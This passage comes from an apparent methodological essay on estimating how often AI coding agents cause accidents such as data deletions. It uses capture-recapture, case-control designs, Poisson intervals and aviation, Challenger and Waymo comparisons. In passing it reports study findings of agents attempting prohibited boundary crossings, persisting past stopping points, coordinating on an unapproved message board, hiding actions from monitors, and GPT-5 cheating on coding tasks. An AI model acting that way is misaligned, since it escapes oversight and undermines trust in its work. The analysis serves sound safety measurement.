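A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the sources are independent, so that being on one list doesn't make an accident more likely to be on the other. Two databases that both rely on the news break this assumption. Suppose there were 120 accidents, of which 60 reached the news. One database picks up 20 of those 60 at random and the other picks up 15. On average they will have 5 in common (20 × 15 ÷ 60), and the formula will give 60. That is the number of accidents in the news but only half the true total, because neither database could have found the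 rest.

If both databases are also more likely to include the most dramatic stories, they will overlap even more. With 10 accidents in common instead of 5, the estimate falls to 30, although there are still 60 accidents in the news and 120 in all. The estimate would be too high if one database covered only English news and the other only Spanish news, because they would have few accidents in common.

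Wang and colleagues compared incidents from AIAAIC and the AIID. The two lists, of 20 and 16 incidents, had six in common, so the formula gives a total of about 53. This is better read as a minimum for newsworthy incidents than as an estimate of all incidents.

A researcher could get a better estimate by combining accident records compiled in different ways. For data deletions, these could be a news-based database and a data recovery company's customer list, if the company asked customers what caused their losses. The two sources wouldn't be fully independent, because large losses are more likely both to make the news and to lead people to pay for recovery.

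### What aviation does differently

Aviation law requires investigations that AI accidents seldom get. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, each member state must have an independent investigation authority. The authority must investigate accidents on the state's territory, as well as serious incidents to aircraft above 2,250 kg, and publish a final report (Kolomiiets, 2026, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*).

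These duties greatly reduce losses at the recording and disclosure filters but don't eliminate them. An industry group classified 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023, and only 57% had led to a published final report. The others may still be in databases, which can list an accident without a final report. But a researcher who needed a full account of the causes would have had to exclude many of them, mostly from countries with fewer resources or weaker compliance.

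Reports of less serious aviation events are subject to much the same filters as reports of AI accidents. Kolomiiets cites interviews in which pilots operating in Greece said that fear of blame and career damage discouraged reporting. Another study found that voluntary reports in the US tend to increase after accidents, so a rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that flying has become less safe. News coverage per fatal accident grew between 1996 and 2017 even though such accidents became less frequent. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that reports to its system, the main voluntary one in the US, can't be used to estimate the total frequency of events or a stable trend.

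A larger dataset doesn't solve the problem either. Kolomiiets combined records of 279,485 aviation events from around the world, but 61% of the source records came from the US accident board's files. The corpus also can't be used for capture-recapture, because the two global lists that might have served as an independent check are already part of it.

Public AI incident databases resemble aviation's voluntary reports more than its accident files. They can reveal new kinds of failure, but nobody is required to report to them. Mandatory reporting doesn't always help outside researchers, though. Europe's central repository for aviation holds about 2.3 million reports from 65 authorities, but the public can't see individual records.

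### What the law requires now

AI laws have begun to require incident reports, but few of these requirements apply yet. The table shows their status in early December 2026. The EU dates reflect an amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Does it apply now? | Must authorities publish the reports? |
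|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The companies that provide these models | Serious incidents | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (such as AI used in hiring) | Providers and the organizations that use the systems | Serious incidents | Not yet: duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Yes | No |
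| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Much the same as in California | Not until January 2027 | No |

The two EU duties send reports to different authorities, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that nobody has a mandate to combine them. Its May 2026 review of the law found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

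Most of the 30 hypothetical deletions would probably fall outside the reporting duties that apply now. Erasing a small company's database does the company serious damage, but it is far from a catastrophe as California defines one. In the EU, the deletion would have to count as serious harm to property, and the duty to report it would fall on the model's provider, which might never hear about it. If a developer did report the deletion, the report would go to a regulator, so the case still wouldn't enter a corpus built from public sources.

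The Observatory wants AI companies to monitor their systems for serious loss-of-control incidents and disclose any they find, according to The News International. The disclosures would help researchers most if companies also published how they had searched. Otherwise, a company that searched harder would appear to have less safe models.

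## Comparing accidents with runs that did not fail

Even a complete record of accidents would leave out the runs that did not fail. Choosing cases because they had the outcome to be explained is called selecting on the dependent variable.

In the hypothetical corpus, the agent had more access than its task needed in 21 of the 30 accidents. As with approval steps, that figure means little until the researcher knows how common excess access is in sessions where nothing went wrong. The usual measure of the link is the odds ratio:

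odds ratio = odds of excess access among accidents ÷ odds of excess access among uneventful sessions

The odds among the accidents are 21 ÷ 9 = 2.33. The rest depends on a number that the corpus doesn't contain.

| Uneventful sessions with excess access (hypothetical) | Odds | Odds ratio | Excess access is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | 3.5 | More common in accidents |
| 70% | 2.33 | 1 | Equally common in both |
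| 90% | 9 | 0.26 | Less common in accidents |

All three rows fit the same 30 accidents. Readers and researchers tend to fill in the missing number from memory. Seawright and Gerring note that case studies often rely informally on "background cases" outside the study. For example, someone who calls an agent's access "unusually broad" is comparing it with sessions that nobody has coded.

### Fast-growing countries

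Political scientists have argued about this problem for decades. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) examined the claim that developing countries grow faster if their governments keep organized labor weak. Researchers had based this claim on a few fast-growing economies, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all of which repressed or co-opted their unions.

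Geddes scored labor repression from 1 to 4 in a much wider set of developing countries and compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982. Slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often as fast-growing ones. Differences in repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and countries with more repression tended to grow slightly more slowly.

Within East Asia alone, the figure was 56%. Average growth was 5.2% a year in East Asia and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing countries from East Asia came close to choosing countries with high growth. A researcher who took coding sessions from a support forum would have the same problem, because people mostly post there after something has gone wrong.

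Geddes points out that this simple test leaves out other influences on growth, so it can't prove that repression has no effect. It does show that the five favorite countries were poor evidence that repression affects growth.

### The flights without damage

The best-known example of this mistake comes from the investigation of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from leaking through a joint in one of the booster rockets.

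The forecast for launch time was 31°F, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. The night before, engineers and managers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, discussed for three hours whether cold affected the O-ring seals. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints an account of the meeting from a 1989 analysis by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. A plot of earlier flights with damaged O-rings played an important part in the discussion. The coldest flight had three damaged O-rings, the most of any flight, but a flight at 75°F had two, and the points formed a rough U. Thiokol told NASA that the temperature data were "not conclusive" and recommended launching.

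The plot left out the flights without damage because people thought that they contributed no information about temperature. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident put them back:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

All four cold flights were damaged, compared with three of the 20 warm ones. If temperature had made no difference, all four cold flights would have been among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 tries. The first column of numbers does not show this pattern because it leaves out the 17 undamaged warm flights.

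The result also depends on what counts as damage. The table covers the joints between booster segments, where the fatal leak occurred. *Examples and applications*, part of an online statistics course, lists 23 of the 24 flights and also records damage to O-rings in the rocket nozzles. Including nozzle damage raises the number of warm flights with damage on that list from 3 to 8 out of 19. All four cold flights had damage either way, but when nozzle damage is included, chance alone would produce that about once in 18 tries. Researchers who compare accidents with uneventful runs therefore have to define the outcome as carefully as the suspected cause.

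Edward Tufte, a specialist in displaying data, later blamed the engineers for not drawing the full plot. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* replies that the engineers had tried to get the launch temperatures of all the flights but didn't have them. They argued instead from two damaged flights. After the 53°F launch, they had found thick black soot behind the first seal along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees, while the soot after the 75°F launch was light gray and covered 30 to 40 degrees. The comparison correctly suggested that cold made the damage worse, but two flights were too few to persuade the managers.

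### Uses of a failure-only study

Geddes accepts that studying only cases with the outcome is ideal for working out how something happens and for finding plausible causes. Someone who studies 30 deletions closely may notice that several agents used a password left in a project file, a possible cause nobody had considered. Reading a random sample of uneventful sessions probably wouldn't have suggested it.

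Researchers can also compare failures with one another. Wang and colleagues asked how failures change as agents get more autonomy. They found all 12 of their kinds of failure at both low and high autonomy, but the failures took different forms. The high-autonomy cases included actions that nobody could undo and harm to people who had never used the agent. This comparison doesn't require data on runs that did not fail, which researchers would need to find out whether autonomy makes failure more likely.

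Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, suggest choosing comparison cases according to the contrast the researcher wants to explain. A study of why some data losses were permanent needs deletions where the data was recovered, while a study of why agents delete data at all needs sessions in which they deleted nothing.

Comparing only failures can also hide a real cause. Collier and Mahoney illustrate this with made-up data. In the full set, the outcome rises by 0.77 for each unit of the cause. Among cases with an outcome of at least 120 on a scale of 200, the increase is only 0.18. Cases with little of the cause reach 120 only if something else raised their outcome, so the cause appears to matter less than it does.

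The same could happen in a study of very large data losses. The study would include an agent with narrow access only if something else, such as missing backups, had made the loss large. Losses in the study might then be similar for narrow and broad access, even if broad access usually leads to larger ones. Collier and Mahoney argue that reconstructing each case in detail is valuable but doesn't remove this bias, because the cases are still an unusual selection.

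### Conditions that every accident shares

The strongest defense of failure-only studies is that they can test whether a condition is necessary, meaning that the outcome can't happen without it. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, argues that the right way to test such a claim is to select cases where the outcome occurred. To test whether revolutions happen only when a state is in crisis, for example, a researcher should collect revolutions and look for one without a crisis. Crises that didn't lead to revolution are irrelevant to this test, because a necessary condition doesn't guarantee the outcome.

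The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued, mainly from France, Russia and China, that military pressure from abroad helps to bring about social revolutions. Geddes also tested this claim on Latin America and found seven serious military defeats without a revolution in the next 20 years, one defeat followed by a revolution, and two revolutions without a recent defeat. If pressure is supposed to be sufficient for revolution in countries like these, the seven defeats count heavily against the claim. If it is supposed to be necessary, only the two revolutions matter, and Dion notes that a looser definition of pressure might reclassify both.

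Dion also shows that a few cases can be enough. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds between two hypotheses: the condition is necessary, or it is merely present in a share *p* of all cases with the outcome. After *n* randomly chosen cases that all have the condition,

probability that the condition is necessary = 1 ÷ (1 + pⁿ)

If *p* is 0.5, one case raises the probability from 50% to 67%, and five raise it to 97%. If *p* is 0.9, it takes 28 cases to pass 95% (Dion's table gives 29).

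In the hypothetical corpus, nine deletions happened without excess access, so excess access isn't necessary unless the coders got all nine wrong. Now suppose that in all 30 accidents the agent could reach a stored password for the live data. If agents can reach such a password in only half of all coding sessions, 30 in a row would almost never happen by chance, and the password looks important. If they can reach one in 97% of sessions, 30 in a row would happen by chance 40% of the time, and the formula gives a probability of only 71% that the password is necessary. The researcher again needs to know about ordinary sessions to choose a sensible *p*.

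A condition can also be necessary but trivial. All 30 agents must have had permission to change the data, or they couldn't have deleted it. But nearly every agent that finished its work safely had that permission too, so it doesn't help explain why these 30 sessions went wrong. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) looks for the conditions and combinations of conditions behind an outcome. *Realists and Idealists in QCA* warns that conditions which pass the method's test for necessity are often trivial. Many users of the method therefore also check a condition's relevance.

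The labor example has the same weakness. Dion points out that some researchers Geddes criticized had called a quiet labor force a prerequisite for growth, which is a claim about necessity. Five fast-growing countries with weak unions fit that claim. But if weak unions are about as common in slow-growing countries, they explain little about why those five grew so fast.

A trivial explanation can still suggest a remedy. Agents without permission to change live data couldn't delete it, but they also couldn't do much of the work people use them for. Analysts could find out how much work would be lost only by studying sessions without accidents.

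### Agents that crossed a boundary

In 20 of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit, the agent's environment let it have an effect outside the limits its operator had approved. The other two were designed experiments in which the effects stayed inside the test environment. In 19 of the 22, the agent had an open connection out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

These accident reports don't show how often the boundaries around agents fail. They were written after an effect had occurred, and an agent can't have an effect outside a boundary unless the boundary lets it through, so a permissive environment is necessary almost by definition. The reports describe the attempt that succeeded, but not how many attempts came before it or how many the environment blocked.

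Bouke separates the two parts of the problem with a simple product. For an agent that is still running,

chance of crossing the boundary = chance of trying × chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed

Two experiments that Bouke cites recorded both attempts and successes. In one, agents tried something prohibited in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In the other, agents tried in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in three (12%). The second set of agents tried slightly more often, but their environment stopped most of the attempts. Someone who saw only the successes might wrongly think that these agents were much better behaved.

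Bouke also counts 13 reports out of 22 that describe the agent carrying on instead of stopping or asking for help. This proves that agents sometimes persist when they should stop, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because an agent that stops in time seldom causes an incident. Five reports don't mention stopping. In one case the agent tried to abort its task but couldn't because the abort command was misconfigured. A report that recorded only the outcome would have made that agent look more persistent than it was.

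### Solved and unsolved tasks

One of the 22 incidents comes with comparison data. During a test in 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models coordinated through a message board that nobody had approved. The test had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. OpenAI reported that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. From these figures, Bouke calculates

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

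A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of tasks discussed, which cancels out. If there were 100, the agents discussed 93 of the 198 never-solved tasks (47%) and 7 of the 700 solved tasks (1%). If there were 50, both shares would be half as large and the ratio would still be 47. An odds ratio would depend on the number discussed, and would be 88 for 100 tasks and 61 for 50.

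The 700 solved tasks make the comparison possible. On its own, the 93% might have been unremarkable, since we would expect the same figure if 93% of all the tasks had never been solved.

The ratio is valid only if OpenAI's percentages all refer to the same 898 tasks. Rounding alone would allow anything from 44 to 51. Bouke also takes "never solved" to mean that agents couldn't complete the task within their limits, but some of the 198 tasks may have been very hard but possible.

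Even a ratio this large shows only an association. Agents probably spent longer on tasks they couldn't solve, which gave them more chances to use the board. If they made ten times as many attempts at each never-solved task, the ratio per attempt would be only 4.7. OpenAI also found that the share of agents that took part was about zero at the three lowest settings for reasoning effort and rose to about 7% at the highest, which makes this explanation more plausible. Messages about a task may also have prompted replies from other agents. To isolate the effect of impossibility, researchers could give agents equal numbers of attempts at possible and impossible versions of the same tasks, without a shared board.

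### Sampling uneventful sessions

Epidemiologists often study rare diseases with case-control studies, which compare patients with a sample of people who don't have the disease. In a case-control study of data deletions, the accidents would be the cases and uneventful sessions the controls. The researcher would define the pool of sessions where the accidents could have happened, such as those with the same kinds of agent in the same months, and draw the controls from it at random. Coders would judge the agents' access in both groups without knowing the outcomes, to guard against hindsight.

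The researcher decides how many controls to draw, so the data can't show how likely a session is to end in an accident. That choice doesn't bias the odds ratio, which is close to the ratio of the risks with and without the factor being studied when accidents are rare.

Suppose that 24 of 60 uneventful sessions (40%) had excess access. The odds ratio is 3.5, with an approximate 95% interval of 1.4 to 8.9. Coding 600 uneventful sessions instead of 60 would narrow the interval only to 1.6 to 7.8, because there are still only 30 accidents. A few controls for each accident are usually enough, which keeps the amount of coding manageable. Getting the sessions is harder, since companies and users hold the logs and may have good reasons not to share them.

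Controls from the wrong source can distort the comparison. If only careful companies share their logs, perhaps 25% of the sampled sessions will have excess access when the true figure is 40%, and the odds ratio will double from 3.5 to 7. The accidents can be unrepresentative as well. If accidents involving excess access were twice as likely to be reported as other accidents, the correct odds ratio would be 1.75 rather than 3.5.

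A third factor can also create an association. In this hypothetical split of the same sessions, excess access makes no difference to either kind of task:

| Kind of task | Accidents with excess access | Uneventful sessions with excess access | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database maintenance | 18 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 1 |
| Everything else | 3 of 10 | 15 of 50 | 1 |
| All tasks | 21 of 30 | 24 of 60 | 3.5 |

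Maintenance accounts for two-thirds of the accidents but only a sixth of the uneventful sessions, and agents doing maintenance usually have broad access. Someone who looked only at the bottom row would therefore attribute the danger to broad access rather than to the maintenance itself.

### Matched pairs

Matching deals with this by pairing each accident with an uneventful session that is similar in other ways, such as the agent and kind of task. Only the pairs that differ in access help to estimate the odds ratio. Suppose that in 12 of the 30 hypothetical pairs only the accident had excess access, and in 4 only the uneventful session did. The odds ratio is then 12 ÷ 4 = 3. The other 14 pairs drop out of the calculation, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.9 to 13.

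Matching accidents too closely with runs that did not fail leaves fewer differences to compare. If a company gives all its agents the same permissions, for example, almost no pairs of sessions from that company will differ in access. Researchers also can't estimate the effect of anything they matched on. If both runs in each pair involve the same kind of task, researchers can't use the pairs to tell whether maintenance is more dangerous than other tasks.

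Researchers can also easily choose matches with the answer in mind. Gisselquist writes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that political scientists quite often admit they chose cases for practical reasons and constructed the pairs afterward. A written matching rule, applied by someone who can't see the access settings, would prevent the most obvious abuse.

### Near misses

Near misses make an attractive comparison group. If an agent issued a destructive command and something stopped it, comparing that session with one that ended in a deletion may show why the outcomes differed.

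In 24 of the 30 hypothetical accidents, the agent could run destructive commands without approval. Suppose a company's logs contain 40 near misses, and the agent needed no approval in 10 of them. The odds ratio is (24 ÷ 6) ÷ (10 ÷ 30) = 12. This may overstate the evidence for approval steps, because the logs record rejected requests but may omit near misses in sessions without approval. If the logs missed 30 of those, counting them would lower the odds ratio to 3.

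Near misses are also the wrong comparison for studying why agents issue destructive commands. If excess access doubled the rates of both deletions and near misses, it would be equally common in both groups, and the odds ratio would be 1. Comparing deletions with sessions that had no destructive command would reveal the effect.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from near misses. Before the Challenger accident, NASA and Thiokol had repeatedly seen O-ring damage, and each safe return made it seem more acceptable. Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, called this "a kind of Russian roulette". The damage should have been a warning. On one flight in 1985, hot gas eroded a nozzle seal by 0.171 inches, although a later analysis put the maximum possible erosion at 0.070 inches. The actual erosion was more than twice what the engineers'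 model allowed, so the model was a poor basis for confidence in the next launch.

### Logs and controlled runs

Complete logs of ordinary use would include both uneventful sessions and near misses. Bouke proposes recording one row for each attempt an agent makes. Each row would record, among other things, whether the agent could have completed the task within its limits, how many attempts it was allowed, whether it tried to cross a boundary or to stop, and whether the environment let it. Such logs take up storage and can expose private data. They can also miss actions that an agent hides from a monitor, which makes its sessions look uneventful.

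None of the 102 safety evaluations that Bouke audited had released everything needed to estimate how often agents finish, stop or cross a boundary at each step. Only 26 had released any step-by-step records, and only 23 distinguished even partly between blocked and successful attempts.

Logs also allow comparisons over time, but the result can depend on the dates chosen. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who studied inflation in Chile up to 1961, when it had fallen to 10% from 33% two years earlier. Hirschman suggested that the country's competing groups would learn to control inflation, but data up to 1972 show no sign that they had. A company that introduces approval steps after its worst month for deletions has a similar problem judging whether they worked, because the next month would probably have been better anyway.

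Controlled runs avoid many of these difficulties, because the researcher decides which runs get the suspected cause. In one experiment that Bouke describes, GPT-5 worked on coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated in 54% of them, but in 9% when it could flag a task for a person to look at. The tasks were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. Bouke adds that we can't tell from the totals whether the model started to cheat and then stopped, or never tried.

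Experiments like this take computing time and use artificial tasks. An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. For the hypothetical study, researchers could run copies of an agent on the same maintenance jobs in a disposable database, giving half the copies excess access, and count the deletions in each half. If deletions are rare, this could take thousands of runs, so the 30 accidents would help researchers choose which jobs to try first.

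## From counts to failure rates

A failure rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, or amount of use. In a controlled experiment, the researcher knows both numbers. A corpus of public reports supplies neither, because three factors together determine how many accidents it contains:

reported accidents = exposure × accidents per unit of exposure × share of accidents reported

The number of reported accidents doubles if agents fail twice as often, if people use them twice as much, or if twice as many of the people affected report what happened. For this reason, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses accident narratives to classify causes but not to calculate rates.

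Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, try to estimate a failure rate from a single accident, the faulty software update that lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They define expected loss as the chance of failure, times the chance that a failure causes harm, times the size of the loss. They set the second factor at 0.9, the third at $500 million, and the product at $440 million, and conclude that the chance of failure was about 0.98 per update. But expected loss is an average over all updates, and $440 million was the loss from one update that failed. If Knight had installed 999 other updates safely, the average loss would have been $440,000, and the same equation would give a chance of failure of about 0.001.

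### Thirty reports and ten million sessions

Suppose people ran 10 million coding sessions in the period the hypothetical corpus covers. The 30 reports then amount to 0.3 reports per 100,000 sessions.

The number of reports would vary by chance even if nothing about the agents changed. Statisticians usually model failure counts with the Poisson distribution, as Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*. This distribution describes how many events occur when each is rare and independent of the others. For a count of 30, the exact 95% interval for the long-run average runs from about 20 to 43. If the average were 20, only about 2.5% of periods would have 30 or more reports, and if it were 43, about 2.5% would have 30 or fewer.

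The share of accidents that people report matters far more:

| Share reported (assumed) | Accidents that happened | Rate per 100,000 sessions | 95% interval from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 300 | 3 | 2 to 4.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 30 | 20 to 43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 300 | 200 to 430 |

The top of each interval is about twice the bottom, but the rate in the last row is 100 times the rate in the first. Publishing only a Poisson interval would make the rate look much more certain than it is. Asking a random sample of users whether an agent had ever deleted their data, and whether they had told anyone, would narrow the range far more than finding another 30 reports.

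The Poisson interval is also too narrow when accidents come in clusters, as when one faulty update affects 12 users. Pan and colleagues show this with counts of disengagements, the moments when a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode, from California test records for December 2017 to November 2019. Monthly counts varied about twice as much as the Poisson model predicts at Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, and about three times as much at Pony AI. Allowing for this raised the standard error of Waymo's trend from 0.011 to 0.016, and its apparent slight improvement could no longer be distinguished from no change. If the hypothetical deletions varied as much as Waymo's disengagements, the interval around 30 would widen to about 15 to 45.

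Researchers also have to choose a unit of exposure. Pan and colleagues mention miles, task-hours and tool calls, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose agent A deletes data 10 times per million sessions and agent B 20 times, but A runs 100 commands per session and B runs 400. B then deletes data twice as often per session but half as often per command. Sessions in which the agent couldn't have changed any live data should not count as exposure. If the agent could change live data in only 2 million of the 10 million sessions, every rate in the table would be five times as high.

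### The rule of three

A company may have tested its agent many times without seeing a single deletion. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained what follows from such a result in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If each run has a probability *p* of an accident and the runs are independent, the chance of no accidents in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

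(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 runs without a deletion, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 per 100,000 sessions, which is higher than any rate in the table above. Ruling out a rate above 3 per 100,000 would take 100,000 runs without a deletion.

The rule assumes independent runs, but tests of AI agents often repeat the same few tasks. Suppose the 300 runs were 10 tasks repeated 30 times each. Kohli's formula for similar models can also serve as a rough guide for the 30 repeats of each task. If the correlation between repeats is 0.1, each set of 30 counts as about 7.7 independent runs. The 300 runs then count as about 77, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 4%. If all repeats of a task end the same way, the 300 runs count as only 10, and the limit is 26% (3 ÷ n gives 30%, which is slightly too high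 for so few runs). Testing more varied tasks would therefore support the company's case more than adding repeats. Even then, the limit applies only to the kinds of task in the test.

An absence of reports is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than an absence of accidents. If people report only one deletion in 100, then 10 million sessions without a report are compatible with a rate of up to 3 deletions per 100,000 sessions. Using 3 ÷ n without adjusting for underreporting would give an upper limit of only 0.03 per 100,000.

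### What counts can show without a denominator

Thirty confirmed and distinct deletions set a floor: at least 30 happened, however many sessions there were.

The number of reported incidents is a minimum, but researchers can roughly estimate the total if they have a plausible figure for the share reported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, does this for a type of cryptocurrency investment scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The FBI received about 62,000 complaints about these scams in 2025. In surveys from 2005 to 2017, only about 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. This suggests that there were about 20 times as many victims as complaints, or 1.24 million. The surveys are old, and some of the scams may not have used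 AI, so a range is better than a single figure. If between 2% and 10% of victims complained, there were between 620,000 and 3.1 million victims.

Researchers can sometimes also estimate a trend. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted an equivalent of deaths per mile driven for the most advanced AI systems. They averaged four measures of trouble: incidents in the AIID, lawsuits, and disclosures (such as banned accounts) by OpenAI and by Anthropic. They measured usage by averaging the number of users, the number of messages, the amount of text processed and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the index of trouble roughly doubled each year, while usage grew by about 350% a year. The ratio of trouble to usage fell by about 80% over the period.

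Trout and colleagues don't present this as an absolute rate, because the measures count very different things. A banned account, for example, may be a harm that the company prevented. They tested the trend by leaving out each measure in turn, and the ratio still fell by at least 69%. Leaving out two at a time reversed the trend in only one of 36 combinations, and that one had very little data for 2023.

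These tests don't address a change in reporting that affects most of the measures. If the share of problems that became public had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, the ratio would have dropped by 80% with no improvement in safety. A similar drop in reporting could easily have happened in the AIID, which relies on a small group of volunteers. The number of AIID incidents in the index roughly doubled while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, and the volunteers probably couldn't have kept up with a 25-fold increase in accidents. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that underreporting is growing. The result is therefore only weak evidence that AI systems became safer.

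### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a more careful procedure for comparing two periods. The analyst starts with a question in a fixed form: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" For the hypothetical study, the question could be "Among coding sessions in which an agent could change live data, how many ended in an unapproved deletion per year?" The subject and opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm.

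The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the number, such as official crash filings |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | No single source is complete |
| 3 | A range estimated by experts | Public data don't support even a rough estimate |
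| 4 | None: the analyst abstains | The plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree |

Confidence in the result cannot exceed confidence in the weaker estimate. If exposure is growing, the trend is "escalating" when harm grows faster than exposure and "mitigating" when it grows more slowly. If exposure is shrinking, the trend is "concentrating" when harm rises relative to exposure and "receding" when it falls relative to exposure.

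Their main example is the estimate, mentioned earlier, of about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which chatbots responded badly to US users seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues had no direct measurement, so they combined partial sources:

1. From figures on ChatGPT's users and market share, they estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
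2. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to all chatbots.
3. From OpenAI's tests of its models, they estimated that 60% of responses in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
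| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with an undesirable response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Harm grew more slowly than exposure, so the trend was classified as "mitigating", with medium confidence. The raw counts would have suggested a worsening trend, since matching records in the AIID rose from 2 to 12.

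Mengesha and colleagues also simulated errors in the estimates, allowing the harm figures to be off by a factor of about 2 and the exposure figures by about 1.5. The simulation gave 59% for "mitigating", 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". The method is designed to move weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is uncertain. With the same inputs, the plain probability that harm per conversation fell by at least 5% is about 82%.

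Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable responses, although the simulation treats harm and exposure as separate estimates. An error in the number of users would therefore change both totals without affecting the fall from 60% to 33%. That fall depends entirely on OpenAI's figures for its own models. OpenAI tested the models on especially challenging conversations, so the true shares were probably lower in both years. It also published no figures for the older models that people were using in early 2024.

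Other chatbots may also have improved less than ChatGPT. If ChatGPT handled two-thirds of the conversations in 2025 and no other chatbot improved, the overall share would still have fallen to about 42%. The direction of the trend is therefore more credible than the totals.

In other cases they abstain. They could not classify the trend in wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, because only a few cases a year are known and nobody keeps a full count of searches by state and local police. For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies, recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50 in a year, but breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40%. They attribute the fall mainly to noise and to changes in which organizations supplied data. They also had no estimate of exposure, since attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported. Exposure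 would be easier to estimate for data deletions, because the companies that run coding agents could count sessions.

### Driverless cars and counted miles

Driverless cars show what exposure data make possible. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the US were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving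 alone before putting them on the market.

Commercial taxi services have since provided most of the miles that test fleets could not. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, more than a quarter of them since February. Less severe outcomes also need fewer miles, because they are more common. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on three main outcomes:

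| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row works out to three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The exact Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is 85% below the human figure. Waymo relies on police reports for this outcome and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so one or two crashes could be missing, but adding them would not change the conclusion.

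In three cities, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries, which its website shows as a reduction of 100% in each. The rule of three gives a better idea of the evidence:

| City | Driverless miles | Highest rate compatible with zero crashes (per million miles) | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
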